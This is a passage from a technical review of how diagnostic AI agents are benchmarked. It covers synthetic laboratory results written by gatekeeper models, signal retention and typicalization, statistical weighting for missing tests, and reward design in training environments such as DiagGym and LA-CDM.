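Here p_synthetic and p_real are the average probabilities that the classifier gives to the right disease group when it reads synthetic and real results, and c is the probability from guessing, 1/50 or 2%. For example, if the average is 7% on synthetic results and 22% on real ones, the retention is (7 − 2)/(22 − 2), or 25%. A retention of 100% would mean that the synthetic results were as informative as real ones, and anything higher would suggest leakage.

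The next table gives retention for models that had the full file, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some models also saw the patient's real earlier results before writing each new one. That makes the task easier, so their rows aren't comparable with those of models that had only the file. The linear classifier used here ignores abnormality marks because DiagGym doesn't write them.

| Model | Type | What it had besides the file | Linear classifier | Boosted classifier |
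|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model by Zhu and colleagues | Trained | Real earlier results | 84% (75–94) | 81% (73–89) |
| DiagGym | Trained | Real earlier results | 77% (67–88) | 82% (74–92) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Prompted | Real earlier results | 25% (14–37) | 46% (37–55) |
| DiagGym | Trained | Nothing | 72% (60–86) | 76% (67–85) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prompted | Nothing | 32% (21–46) | 58% (50–67) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | Nothing | 27% (17–40) | 62% (53–72) |
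| Phi-4 | Prompted | Nothing | 20% (10–31) | 49% (41–57) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Prompted | Nothing | 16% (6–27) | 43% (34–53) |

Given only the file, the prompted gatekeepers kept 16% to 32% of the signal as measured by the linear classifier and 43% to 62% as measured by the boosted one. DiagGym kept about three-quarters by either measure. It kept more than the gatekeepers even with the boosted classifier, which uses abnormality marks that DiagGym never produces.

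The gap between the two classifiers shows that measured retention depends on which classifier is used. Some of the information in the prompted gatekeepers' results depends on thresholds or combinations that the linear classifier can't use. A more capable reader might recover still more, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking, in which both trained models are above every prompted one.

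Retention could also be overstated. The inputs to both classifiers show which tests a patient had, and that set of tests stays largely the same when a model rewrites the results. Part of the signal counted as retained may therefore come from the doctors' choices of tests and not from the synthetic values.

Zhu and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the weak signal from prompted gatekeepers. They had compressed the models to save memory, but an uncompressed Qwen2.5-14B kept 19% of the signal, close to the compressed copy's 16%. More than doubling the gatekeeper's size, from Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen2.5-72B, brought no clear improvement. DiagGym's lead doesn't seem to come from memorised patients either, since it retained 70% by the linear measure on 225 patients held out of its training data.

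The difference probably arises because much of the information in laboratory results is spread across many measurements. The patients in the audit had an average of 54 laboratory measurements each, and most of these are weak evidence on their own. For the man with brucellosis, a prompted gatekeeper would probably get the well-known findings right, such as positive serology. It might then give him an unremarkable platelet count and ordinary liver values, although the infection often shifts both a little. A model trained on thousands of patients could have learned such small shifts. Zhu and colleagues don't break the loss down by test, so this explanation is a guess.

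### Replacing unusual findings with textbook ones

The audit also measured typicalization, replacing a patient's atypical result with the textbook one. Zhu and colleagues call a normal result atypical if at least 60% of real patients with the disease have an abnormal result on that test, and an abnormal result atypical if at most 20% do. The typicalization rate is the share of atypical results that a model changes to typical ones.

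The published rates are the shares of atypically normal results that each gatekeeper changed to abnormal. Qwen2.5-32B changed 39% when it had only the complaint and 61% when it had the full file. The rates also rose for the other prompted gatekeepers, from 36% to 45% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 53% to 61% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 48% to 62% for Phi-4. Most of the increase came from the history, since adding the diagnosis line to it raised the rates by only about two or three points in the three models tested that way. DiagGym has no rate because the calculation needs abnormality marks.

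With the figures assumed earlier for C-reactive protein (normal in 20% of patients with brucellosis and 60% of those with myeloma), a real normal result divides the odds of brucellosis relative to myeloma by three. Among 100 patients with brucellosis, a gatekeeper with a rate of 61% would turn about 12 of the 20 normal results into raised ones. If it left the 80 raised results unchanged, only 8 patients would have a normal result, and a normal result would divide the odds by 7.5. An agent that learned from such patients would give a normal result too much weight.

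However, a rate of 61% isn't excessive in itself. A model given only the disease, drawing each result at random with the right frequencies, would turn at least 60% of atypically normal results into abnormal ones, because at least 60% of patients with that disease have an abnormal result. It would also turn some abnormal results into normal ones, so the overall frequencies would stay right. The published figures don't cover changes in that direction, so they don't show that abnormal results become too common overall. They do show that the individual patient's unusual findings often disappear, and that this happens more when the gatekeeper has hindsight.

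### Why weaker evidence could raise an agent's score

Low signal retention suggests that synthetic results should make diagnosis harder. In one part of the audit, an agent did better with them.

The first agent that Zhu and colleagues tested, based on Qwen2.5-14B, scored about the same with real results, synthetic results or none. A stronger agent based on Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.9 points from real results. One reason is that the agents could order only five laboratory panels, while many of the 50 disease groups need a scan or procedure to diagnose. The team therefore looked separately at eight groups that can usually be diagnosed from those panels, including kidney failure, hepatitis, urinary tract infection and sepsis. The test set had 175 patients in these groups.

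In these patients, real results raised the stronger agent's accuracy by 4.0 points over no results. Synthetic results from a gatekeeper with the full file did at least as well. With them, the agent ranked the right disease group first 1.7 points more often than with real results, a difference that could easily be chance. It placed the right group in its top five 8.0 points more often (interval 2.3 to 13.7), a net gain of 14 patients out of 175. Yet the linear classifier gave the right group an average probability of only 11.0% on these synthetic results, against 26.4% on the real ones, a retention of 37%.

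Both findings can be true because the agent and the classifier use the results differently. Zhu and colleagues suggest that typicalization is the cause. A gatekeeper given the diagnosis supplies the few decisive values the agent needs, while the other values lose information that the classifier would have used.

In an invented example, ten patients have acute kidney failure. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is clearly raised in the first blood sample of seven, and the other three came to hospital too early for it to show. The gatekeeper reports raised creatinine for nine of the ten, so an agent that relies mainly on creatinine suspects kidney failure in nine patients instead of seven. The classifier also uses potassium, bicarbonate, phosphate and many other values. If the gatekeeper's versions of these hardly vary with the disease, the classifier can lose more accuracy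 from them than it gains from creatinine.

Low retention therefore doesn't guarantee that an environment is hard. Synthetic results can weaken the overall evidence for a diagnosis and still make that diagnosis easier to find for an agent that relies on a few familiar signs.

The agent's top-five accuracy was 9.1 points higher when the gatekeeper had the full file than when it had only the complaint. Telltale wording doesn't seem to explain this gain, since terms such as "elevated" or "consistent with" appeared in only 0.4% of the gatekeeper's results in these disease groups, whether it had the full file or only the complaint. But the agent never worked with a gatekeeper that had only the history, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the diagnosis line from that of the history.

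Another possible explanation is that the agent and the gatekeeper were both Qwen2.5-32B, so the agent was reading results written by a copy of itself. If both associate kidney failure with the same results, the agent may recognise the condition more easily from the copy's results than from a real patient's. Pairing the agent with a gatekeeper model from another company would test this.

The finding is also fragile. Zhu and colleagues chose the eight disease groups after the main tests had failed, although they fixed the list before looking at the agent's results for each group. They made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. The weaker agent showed no such gain, but it made little use of any laboratory results.

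### Scans, biopsies and stronger gatekeepers

The audit covers only laboratory results. A laboratory value is a number with a unit, which leaves little room for a hint. A radiology or pathology report is several sentences of prose, and a gatekeeper with access to the diagnosis can include details that point to it. Zhu and colleagues warn that leakage may be larger in these reports. The synthetic results that supported Erdheim-Chester disease in SDBench's transcript were a biopsy and X-rays, so the audit provides little evidence that they didn't leak the diagnosis.

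Qiu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on written reports. They measured how much reports of the same kind of examination differ from one patient to another. Real reports scored 0.43 on their scale and DiagGym's scored 0.38. Among the prompted models, MedGemma scored 0.34, DeepSeek-v3 0.24 and Qwen2.5-72B 0.18. Prompted models therefore tend to write similar reports for different patients. These reports may contain too little about each patient's disease, or they may repeat a standard description of it, but the measure doesn't show which.

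The models in the audit were also much weaker than the best available ones. The team ran everything on its own server to keep patient records private, which ruled out commercial models such as o4-mini, SDBench's gatekeeper. The largest was a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024. A stronger gatekeeper may model more accurately how laboratory values vary within a disease and so keep more of the signal. It may also be better at making a case look typical. Zhu and colleagues caution against extending their retention figures to such models.

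All the patients came from one American hospital and had common emergency conditions, while SDBench's cases often involve rare diseases, for which a model has fewer examples to draw on. The audit also covers only tests that doctors chose to order, as do the evaluations of DiagGym and EHRWorld.

### The wording of the case had a larger effect

The same audit found a much larger effect in the text the agent reads at the start. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and asked for a diagnosis without any tests. The models chose the right disease group for 25.4% of patients on average when the description used information recorded on arrival, such as the complaint, the vital signs and known earlier illnesses. The average rose to 39.7% with a summary written in the style of DiagGym's cases and to 45.3% with the history in the discharge summary.

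The advantage was therefore 14 to 20 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for telling a model the diagnosis when it writes laboratory results. The advantage remained when the team deleted the names of diagnoses from every version. A summary that mentions "black, tarry stools" points to bleeding in the gut without naming it. In a test with a rule fixed in advance, the advantage appeared again in 1,091 other patients, at 11 and 18 points.

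These figures are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because MIMIC-IV lacks emergency doctors' bedside notes and a doctor might well have learned about the black stools by asking. Six agents that could order tests and receive real results also scored higher with the richer texts, by 7.2 points with the summary and 12.5 with the discharge history, but their ranking hardly changed.

### What the audit recommends

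Zhu and colleagues recommend building the opening text from information recorded on arrival, or at least publishing a score for that version alongside the main one. They also advise builders not to rely on filters that remove the names of diagnoses. Their copy of DiagGym's filter rejected about a third of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 47% of those it accepted still contained a word from the diagnosis.

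For synthetic results, they sensibly recommend publishing signal retention, and checking that an agent uses test results at all before attributing a difference in scores to the gatekeeper. An agent that ignores its laboratory results will score the same whether the gatekeeper is good or bad.

They advise giving the gatekeeper only information from the patient's arrival, where possible. That advice is harder to accept for unreported tests, because results written without the diagnosis can contradict the source case. As measured by the classifiers, laboratory results written with the full file never revealed more about the diagnosis than real ones did, so for these tests contradicting the case seems a greater risk than giving the diagnosis away.

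Measuring retention takes modest computing power. The whole audit used about 155 hours of GPU time on a server with four consumer-grade cards. But training the classifier requires many patients with the same disease, and SDBench has only 304 cases spread over a wide range of diagnoses. Its builders could instead run their gatekeeper on hospital records, hide results that doctors recorded, and compare the gatekeeper's answers with the actual laboratory results.

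## Can an agent be scored without inventing any result?

An evaluator can avoid synthetic results by using only recorded ones and correcting for the gaps with statistics. In machine learning, choosing which measurements to pay for before making a prediction is called active feature acquisition. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem of evaluating a new agent from old records in which doctors chose the tests. The task is to estimate how often the agent would misdiagnose the same kinds of patients, and how much it would spend, if it chose the tests itself.

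This would be easy if every patient had had every test. The evaluator would run the agent on each patient, reveal the results it ordered and average the outcome. In symbols:

J = Σ C(x, y) × P(x, y)

Here x is a complete set of test results, y is the diagnosis, and C(x, y) is the agent's average cost on such a patient, including the cost of mistakes. Running the agent gives C(x, y). P(x, y) is how common each combination of results and diagnosis is, and it is harder to obtain because real records lack the results of tests that weren't done. Whether it can be estimated depends on why those results are missing.

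### Three kinds of missing result

Broken equipment leaves results missing completely at random, because the gaps have nothing to do with the patient.

Statisticians call results "missing at random" if whether they are missing depends only on recorded information. Suppose every record includes the patient's temperature, doctors scan most patients with a high temperature and few of the others, and nothing else about the patient affects the choice. Scanned and unscanned patients with the same temperature are then comparable.

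Results are missing not at random if the gaps depend on something that the record lacks, such as the unrecorded spine examinations that decided who had an MRI scan. The same is true if an author leaves out an electrophoresis result because it was normal, since the gap then depends on the missing value itself. Von Kleist and colleagues show how to correct for some of these gaps. If doctors chose CT based on an ultrasound that only some patients had, the method corrects for the missing ultrasounds first and then for the missing scans. If nobody recorded the reason for any patient, there is no general way to correct for the gaps from the data.

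Most of the methods below assume that results are missing at random and that a test doesn't change the patient. The second assumption is reasonable for a blood test but less so for coronary angiography, an invasive scan of the heart's arteries that can cause bleeding.

### Filling in the gaps

One approach is to fill the gaps in every record with estimated values, so the agent can order any test. The crudest version fills each gap with an average. Suppose half of the untested patients would have a C-reactive protein of 5 milligrams per litre and the other half 155. The agent would see the average, 80, for all of them and infer moderate inflammation, although no patient has that value. Von Kleist and colleagues found this method in several earlier papers and showed that it generally gives a biased estimate of the agent's performance.

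A better version, multiple imputation, draws several plausible values for each missing result from a statistical model, runs the agent with each of them and averages the scores. DiagGym generates results in a similar way, and both methods raise the question of whether the model should be given the diagnosis. If it is, and its probabilities are slightly off, the filled-in values can be stronger evidence for the diagnosis than real ones would be.

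Leaving the diagnosis out causes a different error. A model that fills in *Brucella* serology from the three complaints alone will make it positive equally often in patients with and without brucellosis, so the test will appear useless. As von Kleist and colleagues put it, this method assumes that a missing test adds nothing to the data already recorded, although the purpose of the exercise is to find out what a test adds.

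### Blocking and weighting

The other approach never invents a value. The program blocks any order for a missing test, as a "not available" reply does, and the evaluator then corrects the score for the patients this affects. If the agent orders a test that a patient's record lacks, the evaluator drops that patient and gives more weight to similar patients who had the test:

weight = 1 / P(record contains every test the agent ordered | information in every record)

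This rule applies to an agent that always makes the same choice given the same information. An agent that chooses partly at random can continue with the available tests, but its score needs a second correction for the choices the program blocked.

Suppose 100 patients have abdominal pain, and every record says whether the illness looked severe or mild on arrival. The agent always orders a CT scan and then gives a diagnosis.

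| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| CT result on record | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct diagnoses among those with a CT result | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Weight of each patient with a CT result | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.2 = 5 | |
| Correct diagnoses after weighting | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The raw score is 42 out of 50, or 84%. It is too high because four-fifths of the scanned patients were severely ill, and the agent is better at diagnosing those patients. Weighting the severe and mild groups so that each counts as 50 patients again lowers the score to 75%.

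The corrected score is less precise. Each scanned patient with a mild illness now counts as five patients, so one more correct diagnosis in that group would raise the score by five percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus 16 points, compared with 10 for the raw score.

The correction also fails if severity wasn't the only reason for a scan. Perhaps the doctors scanned the ten mildly ill patients whose abdomens felt rigid, didn't record the rigidity, and those patients were easier to diagnose. If the agent would have been right in only 18 of the other 40, its true score would be (45 + 6 + 18)/100, or 69%, and no one could detect the error from the records.

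Ordinary replay would instead let the agent continue without the CT result and score the diagnosis it reached. That score measures how well the agent copes with the gaps in these particular records and what it can infer from them. Its performance in a hospital that could perform the scan may be quite different.

### Every test needs some chance of being on record

If the doctors had never scanned a mildly ill patient, the weight for that group would be 1/0, and no calculation could give the agent's score. Scoring the agent therefore requires positivity, which means that for every kind of patient, the doctors had some chance of doing all the tests the agent would order.

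How demanding this is depends on which records a method can use. Suppose the agent orders a CT scan and a blood culture, and a patient's record includes both tests and an ultrasound. A method that needs the doctors to have made exactly the same choices as the agent can't use that record. A method that needs complete records can't use it either if the patient never had an MRI scan. Blocking with weighting can use it, because it needs only the tests that the agent ordered. Von Kleist and colleagues cite a study of monitoring and treatment in people with HIV in which a similar method used the data 50 times as efficiently as one that needed matching choices.

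The advantage shrinks as the agent orders more tests, and disappears for an agent that orders all of them. Even the weaker requirement can fail in medicine, because doctors tend to order similar tests for similar patients. If they rarely order a test for a certain kind of patient, there are almost no records for judging an agent that would order it.

### How well the correction works

To check the methods, von Kleist and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases, deleted results according to known rules, and compared each estimate with the agent's true performance on the complete data. In the first experiment, 11.71% of cases still had every result. Three common shortcuts gave biased estimates: filling in averages, blocking without weighting, and using only the complete cases without weighting. The weighted estimates came close to the true performance. Blocking with weighting needed the least data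 for an agent that ordered each costly test half the time.

In another experiment, only 0.007% of cases were complete, and every weighting method failed for an agent that ordered everything. Blocking with weighting still did fairly well when some of the reasons for testing were missing from the data, but the team warns that the consequences could be worse in real use. The same method was far off when the tests changed the patient.

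In a companion paper, von Kleist and colleagues cover records that show which tests were done but not in what order, as is often true of published case reports. They used simulated cases and two real datasets (35,562 credit applications and 32,561 people's incomes), again with artificial gaps. The weighted estimates were generally accurate, but neither paper used clinical records, and the simulated agents had only two groups of measurements to choose from.

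Clinical records came in with Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, published in October. They measure a testing strategy by how much it reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, and they found that this measure undervalues rare tests. The total uncertainty after a test has two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty that remains even with unlimited records + uncertainty from having few records

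If only three patients in a database had a bone-marrow culture, a model has too little data to interpret a positive result reliably. A calculation based on total uncertainty would score the culture lower for this, even though the problem is the shortage of data and not the test. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore separately estimate the uncertainty that doesn't come from this shortage, and use only that estimate.

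They tested this on intensive-care records with real gaps, where the task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They assumed that doctors chose tests based only on patients' demographics and vital signs. The correction reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking of testing strategies, probably because it wasn't precise enough to change their order. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark, which is mainly used to rank agents. The reference values came from a larger set of the same records, with the same kinds of gaps, so the experiment couldn't show whether the assumption about doctors was right.

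Missing results also affect what an agent learns. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) states that its method for training a model to choose measurements from incomplete data needs the same conditions as the evaluation methods: results missing at random, tests that don't change the outcome, and enough records of each test. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that even completely random gaps can lower the apparent value of a series of tests, although they leave the value of a single test unchanged. For example, a screening test that is useful only when followed by a second test will seem less worthwhile if the second result is often missing. Hiding recorded results at random, which would make "not available" less revealing, could therefore teach an agent to avoid multi-step work-ups.

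Rezvan and colleagues also compared ways of learning from such data. Filtering the data can require exponentially more training cases as the number of possible measurements grows. If each of ten results is present in half of all records, independently of the others, only about one record in a thousand has all ten. With a model that fills in the missing results, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of measurements the agent may take, which is usually much smaller. Filling in the missing results recovered the lost performance in many of their experiments, so inventing values may be more practical for training.

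### Free-text orders and published cases

None of these experiments involved a language model that could order any test in medicine. With free-text orders, the evaluator would have to decide whether two differently worded orders are the same test, then estimate how often each combination of tests is on record for each kind of patient. The weighting also becomes unworkable as the number of tests grows. Physicians ordered about seven tests per case in SDBench. If each of seven tests had an independent 60% chance of being in the file, all seven would be there in 2.8% of cases. Only eight or nine of SDBench's 304 cases would then count towards the score, each with a weight of about 36.

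Published teaching cases have a deeper problem, because their authors choose what to print after they know the diagnosis and the results. The basic method in von Kleist and colleagues assumes that the diagnosis has no effect on which results are missing. They say the method can easily be extended to allow for one, but an extension wouldn't help if case authors printed only abnormal electrophoresis results. Every result on file would then be abnormal, and no weighting of the patients who had one could represent patients with normal results.

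Estimating the weights also requires many similar patients, and a collection of rare diseases may contain only one patient of each kind. Even perfect weights would correct only for the missing tests. The score would still reflect performance on the unusual cases that a journal's editors selected, though that may be all the benchmark's builders want.

Hospital records with a short menu of tests are a more realistic place to start. Zhu and colleagues kept only patients who had all five panels on their agent's menu, so no results were missing, but those patients may well have been sicker than those left out. Weighting could extend the score based on real results to the wider group, provided that the records contain the main reasons doctors ordered the panels.

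### Scoring one step at a time

A simpler method is to ask the agent for one decision at a time and never carry out its orders. Qiu and colleagues do this in one part of DiagBench, their benchmark for diagnostic agents. They explain that missing results would keep interrupting an agent that ran a whole work-up on hospital records.

For each patient, the agent receives the opening information and the real results up to some point in the recorded sequence of examinations, and must suggest the next examination. GPT-4o checks whether the suggestion appears anywhere in the rest of the sequence, and the suggestion counts as a hit if it does. At the next turn, the agent receives the result of the examination that the doctors actually did, regardless of what it suggested. At the last turn, it has all the results in the sequence and must give a diagnosis. The 750 cases from MIMIC-IV provide 4,485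 such turns, 3,735 for examinations and 750 for diagnoses.

Because every result is real, a bad suggestion can't affect later turns, and all agents face the same 4,485 questions. The best agent was DiagAgent-14B, which Qiu and colleagues trained by trial and error inside DiagGym. Its suggestions were hits 68.49% of the time, and it diagnosed 87.87% of patients correctly. The general-purpose models had hit rates below 30%, yet the best competitor was only about nine percentage points behind on diagnosis.

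The main weakness of the method is that it treats the doctors' choices as the answer key. If the man with fever, weight loss and back pain were one of the patients, and his record contained a blood culture but no *Brucella* serology, an agent would score a miss for suggesting serology and a hit for suggesting a routine test of little value that the doctors had ordered out of habit. The sequences are also short, with about five examinations per patient, compared with about 41 for the MIMIC-IV patients on whom Qiu and colleagues tested DiagGym. If the sequences leave out some of what the doctors did, even a test that the patient had could count as a miss.

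A high hit rate can therefore partly reflect familiarity with one hospital's habits. DiagAgent learned in an environment built from the same hospital's records, and part of its reward was for recommending relevant examinations. On 1,507 cases from three other sources, including published case reports and outpatient notes, its hit rate was 65.30% and GPT-4o's was 52.09%. That gap is much smaller than on the MIMIC-IV cases, which fits this explanation, but the cases also differed in other ways, and the list of correct examinations came from the case text instead of hospital records.

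The method also leaves out much of what makes choosing tests difficult. The program controls when the agent orders tests and when it diagnoses, so the score doesn't show whether the agent would stop ordering too early. The diagnosis score measures how well the agent interprets evidence the doctors gathered. DiagAgent's accuracy was much lower, about 63%, when it had to choose its own tests and DiagGym generated the results.

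Physicians could reduce unfair misses by judging the orders directly. Qiu and colleagues had senior physicians write 3,318 weighted criteria for 399 of DiagBench's cases, including which examinations should come first and which diseases the agent must rule out. The team applied these criteria to full work-ups with generated results, but a physician doesn't need the result of a serology test to judge whether ordering it made sense.

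## What changes in scores, costs and training when the reply changes?

Physicians can judge an agent's orders without seeing any results, but most benchmarks mainly publish the agent's diagnostic accuracy. The gatekeeper's replies to orders for unreported tests affect both this accuracy and how much the agent spends. They also affect what an agent learns if researchers train it in the environment.

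### One agent and 1,000 patients

An invented example shows how far a score could move. Of 1,000 patients with fever, weight loss and back pain, 400 have brucellosis and 600 have another disease. The agent orders *Brucella* serology for everyone. It diagnoses brucellosis if the result is positive and the other disease otherwise. If every patient were really tested, the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity assumed earlier would give 360 + 570 = 930 correct diagnoses, or 93.0%.

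Now suppose authors report serology in 80% of brucellosis cases and 10% of the others. The files contain a result for 380 patients, and the agent diagnoses 345 of them correctly. Its accuracy on the other 620 patients, 80 with brucellosis and 540 without, depends on the reply. The last column of the table shows what would happen if authors reported the same number of results but chose them without regard to the diagnosis.

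| Reply when serology is missing | Accuracy if authors report it in 80% of brucellosis cases and 10% of others | Accuracy if authors report it in 38% of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| "Not available" | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Normal by default | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| The most likely result for the true diagnosis | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| A random result with realistic frequencies | 93.0% | 93.0% |

When the reply is "not available", the agent gains 16 points purely from the authors' choices about what to report, because serology is mostly missing in patients who don't have brucellosis. A default-normal reply gives the same score here but could do more harm in a longer work-up, because a negative result seems to settle the question, whereas an agent told "not available" still has a reason to order a blood culture.

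Always returning the most likely result gives a higher score than real tests would, because the simulated test never makes a mistake. Drawing results at random with realistic frequencies gives the same score as real tests.

### Two runs of the same case

Random results also make scores vary from run to run. Suppose that in 60 of a benchmark's 304 cases, the agent's diagnosis depends on one invented result, which points to the right disease nine times out of ten. The number of these cases that the agent gets right has a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.3. Two standard deviations would move the benchmark score by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and two equally good agents could differ by two points through luck.

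If the environment stores each result and gives it to every agent, luck in the results no longer causes differences between agents' scores. But the whole benchmark then depends on one set of random draws. If the man's stored serology is negative, every agent that orders it gets a misleading result. Builders could store five sets of results and average the scores, which would reduce the variation from 1.5 points to about 0.7. Some variation would remain because language models usually choose words partly at random and may order different tests each time.

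This variation makes it hard to measure the effect of changing a gatekeeper. Fang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on KlinikeBench, replacing other parts of the environment. They first gave finished transcripts to different judges, so any change in the scores came from the judges. GPT-6 Astra stayed first, sometimes tied with Claude Opus 5.5, under every judge but one. When they replaced the model that plays the patient, they had to run new encounters, because a different answer can lead the agent to a different next question. The scores shifted and the ranking mostly held, but some of the changes in rank may have been chance, since each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points. Replacing a gatekeeper for test results also requires new encounters, so its effect will be just as hard to separate from chance.

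### Evidence from simulated patients

Zhu and colleagues cite PULSE-CARE, an audit by Dutta and colleagues (2026), which found that agents' scores change substantially when a different program plays the patient. A score is therefore valid only for the simulator that produced it. PULSE-CARE concerns patients' answers rather than test results, so it is only indirect evidence about gatekeepers that invent laboratory values.

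*The Average Patient* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. An AI system interviewed simulated psychiatric patients and rated their depression on the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question questionnaire. When the simulated patients worked from real people's symptom profiles, the system put 42–61% of them in the right severity band, depending on which model played the patient. When the patient model received only a severity level, the share fell to 20–26%. Patients assigned a level from mild to moderately severe were almost always rated as more depressed than that. The simulated patients had overstated their condition, but a benchmark would count the mismatch as the interviewer's error.

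A gatekeeper that relies mainly on the name of a disease could make a similar mistake. Physicians who reviewed results for Qiu and colleagues said over-extrapolation was a common failure of the prompted models. If a gatekeeper exaggerates findings by extrapolating from the diagnosis, the disease becomes easier to recognise and a diagnostic agent's score will probably rise.

### What SDBench's costs assume

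SDBench reports the accuracy of the diagnosis and the cost of each work-up. All the MAI-DxO versions in the table used o3 as their language model. Nori and colleagues published these results in 2025, and much stronger models now exist.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
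| MAI-DxO with a limited budget | 304 | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These costs include tests whose results the gatekeeper invented, so they are realistic only if an invented result would lead to the same next steps as a real one. Suppose a needle biopsy costs $2,000 and gives a clear answer in 80% of attempts. A hospital that repeats it until it gets a clear answer will need 1.25 biopsies on average, at a cost of $2,500. If the gatekeeper always describes a clear specimen, the agent pays only $2,000. A misleading invented result raises the cost instead, because the agent pays for further tests that a real result would have made unnecessary.

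The costs of ordering too many tests are probably too low as well. In a real hospital, extra tests sometimes produce false alarms, which lead to more tests. A gatekeeper that writes every result to fit one diagnosis will rarely produce false alarms. SDBench also has no healthy patients, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often an agent diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Both problems favour agents that order many tests, such as o3, whose average bill was $7,850.

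Questions are very cheap in comparison. The flat $300 visit fee covers all the questions an agent asks before its next test order. All 15 questions about the 63-year-old woman, including nine with invented answers, counted as one visit. MAI-DxO takes advantage of this by looking for cheaper ways to get the same information. In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about it directly and reached the diagnosis for $795, while o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The gatekeeper confirmed that the patient had drunk it, but a real patient might have denied it.

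On the 56 most recent cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.9% of the time whether it ordered tests in batches or one by one. Ordering one by one cost $3,991 per case instead of $5,084, presumably because some early results made later tests unnecessary. The saving therefore depends on what those early results show, including any the gatekeeper invented. The physicians worked one step at a time, while the main AI results come from batches, so the comparison made the AI systems look more expensive than they needed to be.

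If an environment replies "not available", its designers have to decide whether to charge for the order. If they don't, an agent can find out for free which tests the file contains. If they do, the agent pays for a test that returned no result, and its total cost depends partly on which results the case author reported.

### Does the same gatekeeper make the comparison fair?

The synthetic results in SDBench can be wrong, and their errors may not affect physicians and models equally, even though both got their information from the same gatekeeper. A physician or model that orders more tests will usually receive more invented results. A language model may also interpret another model's writing more easily than a physician does, especially when both models come from the same company, as o3 and the gatekeeper o4-mini do.

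Differences in the synthetic results probably don't explain most of the gap of about 60 points between the physicians and the best systems. Other differences probably mattered more. The 21 physicians were all generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and they couldn't use search engines. But o3 and the budget version of MAI-DxO differ by only 1.3 points, or four cases out of 304. A few lucky or unlucky synthetic results could reverse their order, though they probably wouldn't explain the threefold difference in cost.

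Nori and colleagues do not report how much of each agent's bill was for synthetic results, or how accuracy compared between cases with many and few of them. They could presumably calculate both, because the published transcript marks each answer as real or synthetic.

### Training with "unavailable"

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called LA-CDM only on real test results. They used the same 2,400 patients as Hager and colleagues, each with one of four abdominal diseases. One language model fills two roles, first naming the most likely disease with a level of confidence, then deciding whether to order a test or give a diagnosis. If the record lacks the test, the environment returns a message that it is unavailable and prompts the agent to choose a different action.

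The agent learns to order tests by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a score called the reward tells it how well it did. It attempts the same patient several times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Its reward for a work-up is:

reward = fixed amount for the diagnosis − total cost of the tests performed

The fixed amount is positive for a correct diagnosis and negative for a wrong one. There is also a penalty for replies in the wrong format.

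LA-CDM averaged 81.3% accuracy across the four diseases, at a cost of $1,296 per patient. Before training, it averaged 64.5% at $1,522. A version trained without the cost term averaged 82.3% at $1,428, so the cost term saved about $130 per patient and lowered accuracy by one point. The same underlying model reached 92.8% when the team trained it to diagnose from all the information on record, which would cost $3,793 per patient.

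Bani-Harouni and colleagues discuss the implications of unavailable tests in a short paragraph on limitations. They say that the agent can explore only a limited range of work-ups, because the records contain only tests that doctors chose. It can learn to skip unnecessary tests but not to find a new strategy, and they suggest that simulating the missing results could remove this limit. They don't discuss whether the agent could use an "unavailable" reply as a clue to the diagnosis.

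The reward subtracts the cost of tests performed, so ordering a missing test presumably doesn't reduce it, and an agent could learn to order a test partly to find out whether the doctors had done it. Suppose the records contain a CT scan for 80% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of those with cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. If the agent considers the two equally likely and receives "unavailable" for a CT scan, the probability of appendicitis falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.60), or 25%.

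Training could also teach the agent to undervalue tests that doctors seldom order. If an excellent test is on record for only 30% of patients, the agent benefits from at most 30% of its orders for that test. It could still learn to order this test first and choose another when the result is missing, but the training signal for doing so is weaker.

The trained agent most often ordered an ultrasound for suspected cholecystitis (64.9% of cases) and a CT scan for appendicitis (85.1%), as guidelines recommend. This agreement doesn't show that the agent learned which tests are most informative. The doctors who treated these patients probably followed similar guidelines, so an agent that had learned only which tests are usually on record might make the same choices.

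### Training with a result for every order

DiagAgent, by Qiu and colleagues, never receives "unavailable" during training, because DiagGym generates a result for every examination it orders. It learns with the same algorithm as LA-CDM, in five attempts per patient, but from a different reward:

reward = 1 if the diagnosis is correct + 0.5 × F1 + 0.1 if it finishes within 12 turns

Here F1 compares the agent's orders with a reference list of examinations from the patient's record, and both missed and extra examinations lower it.

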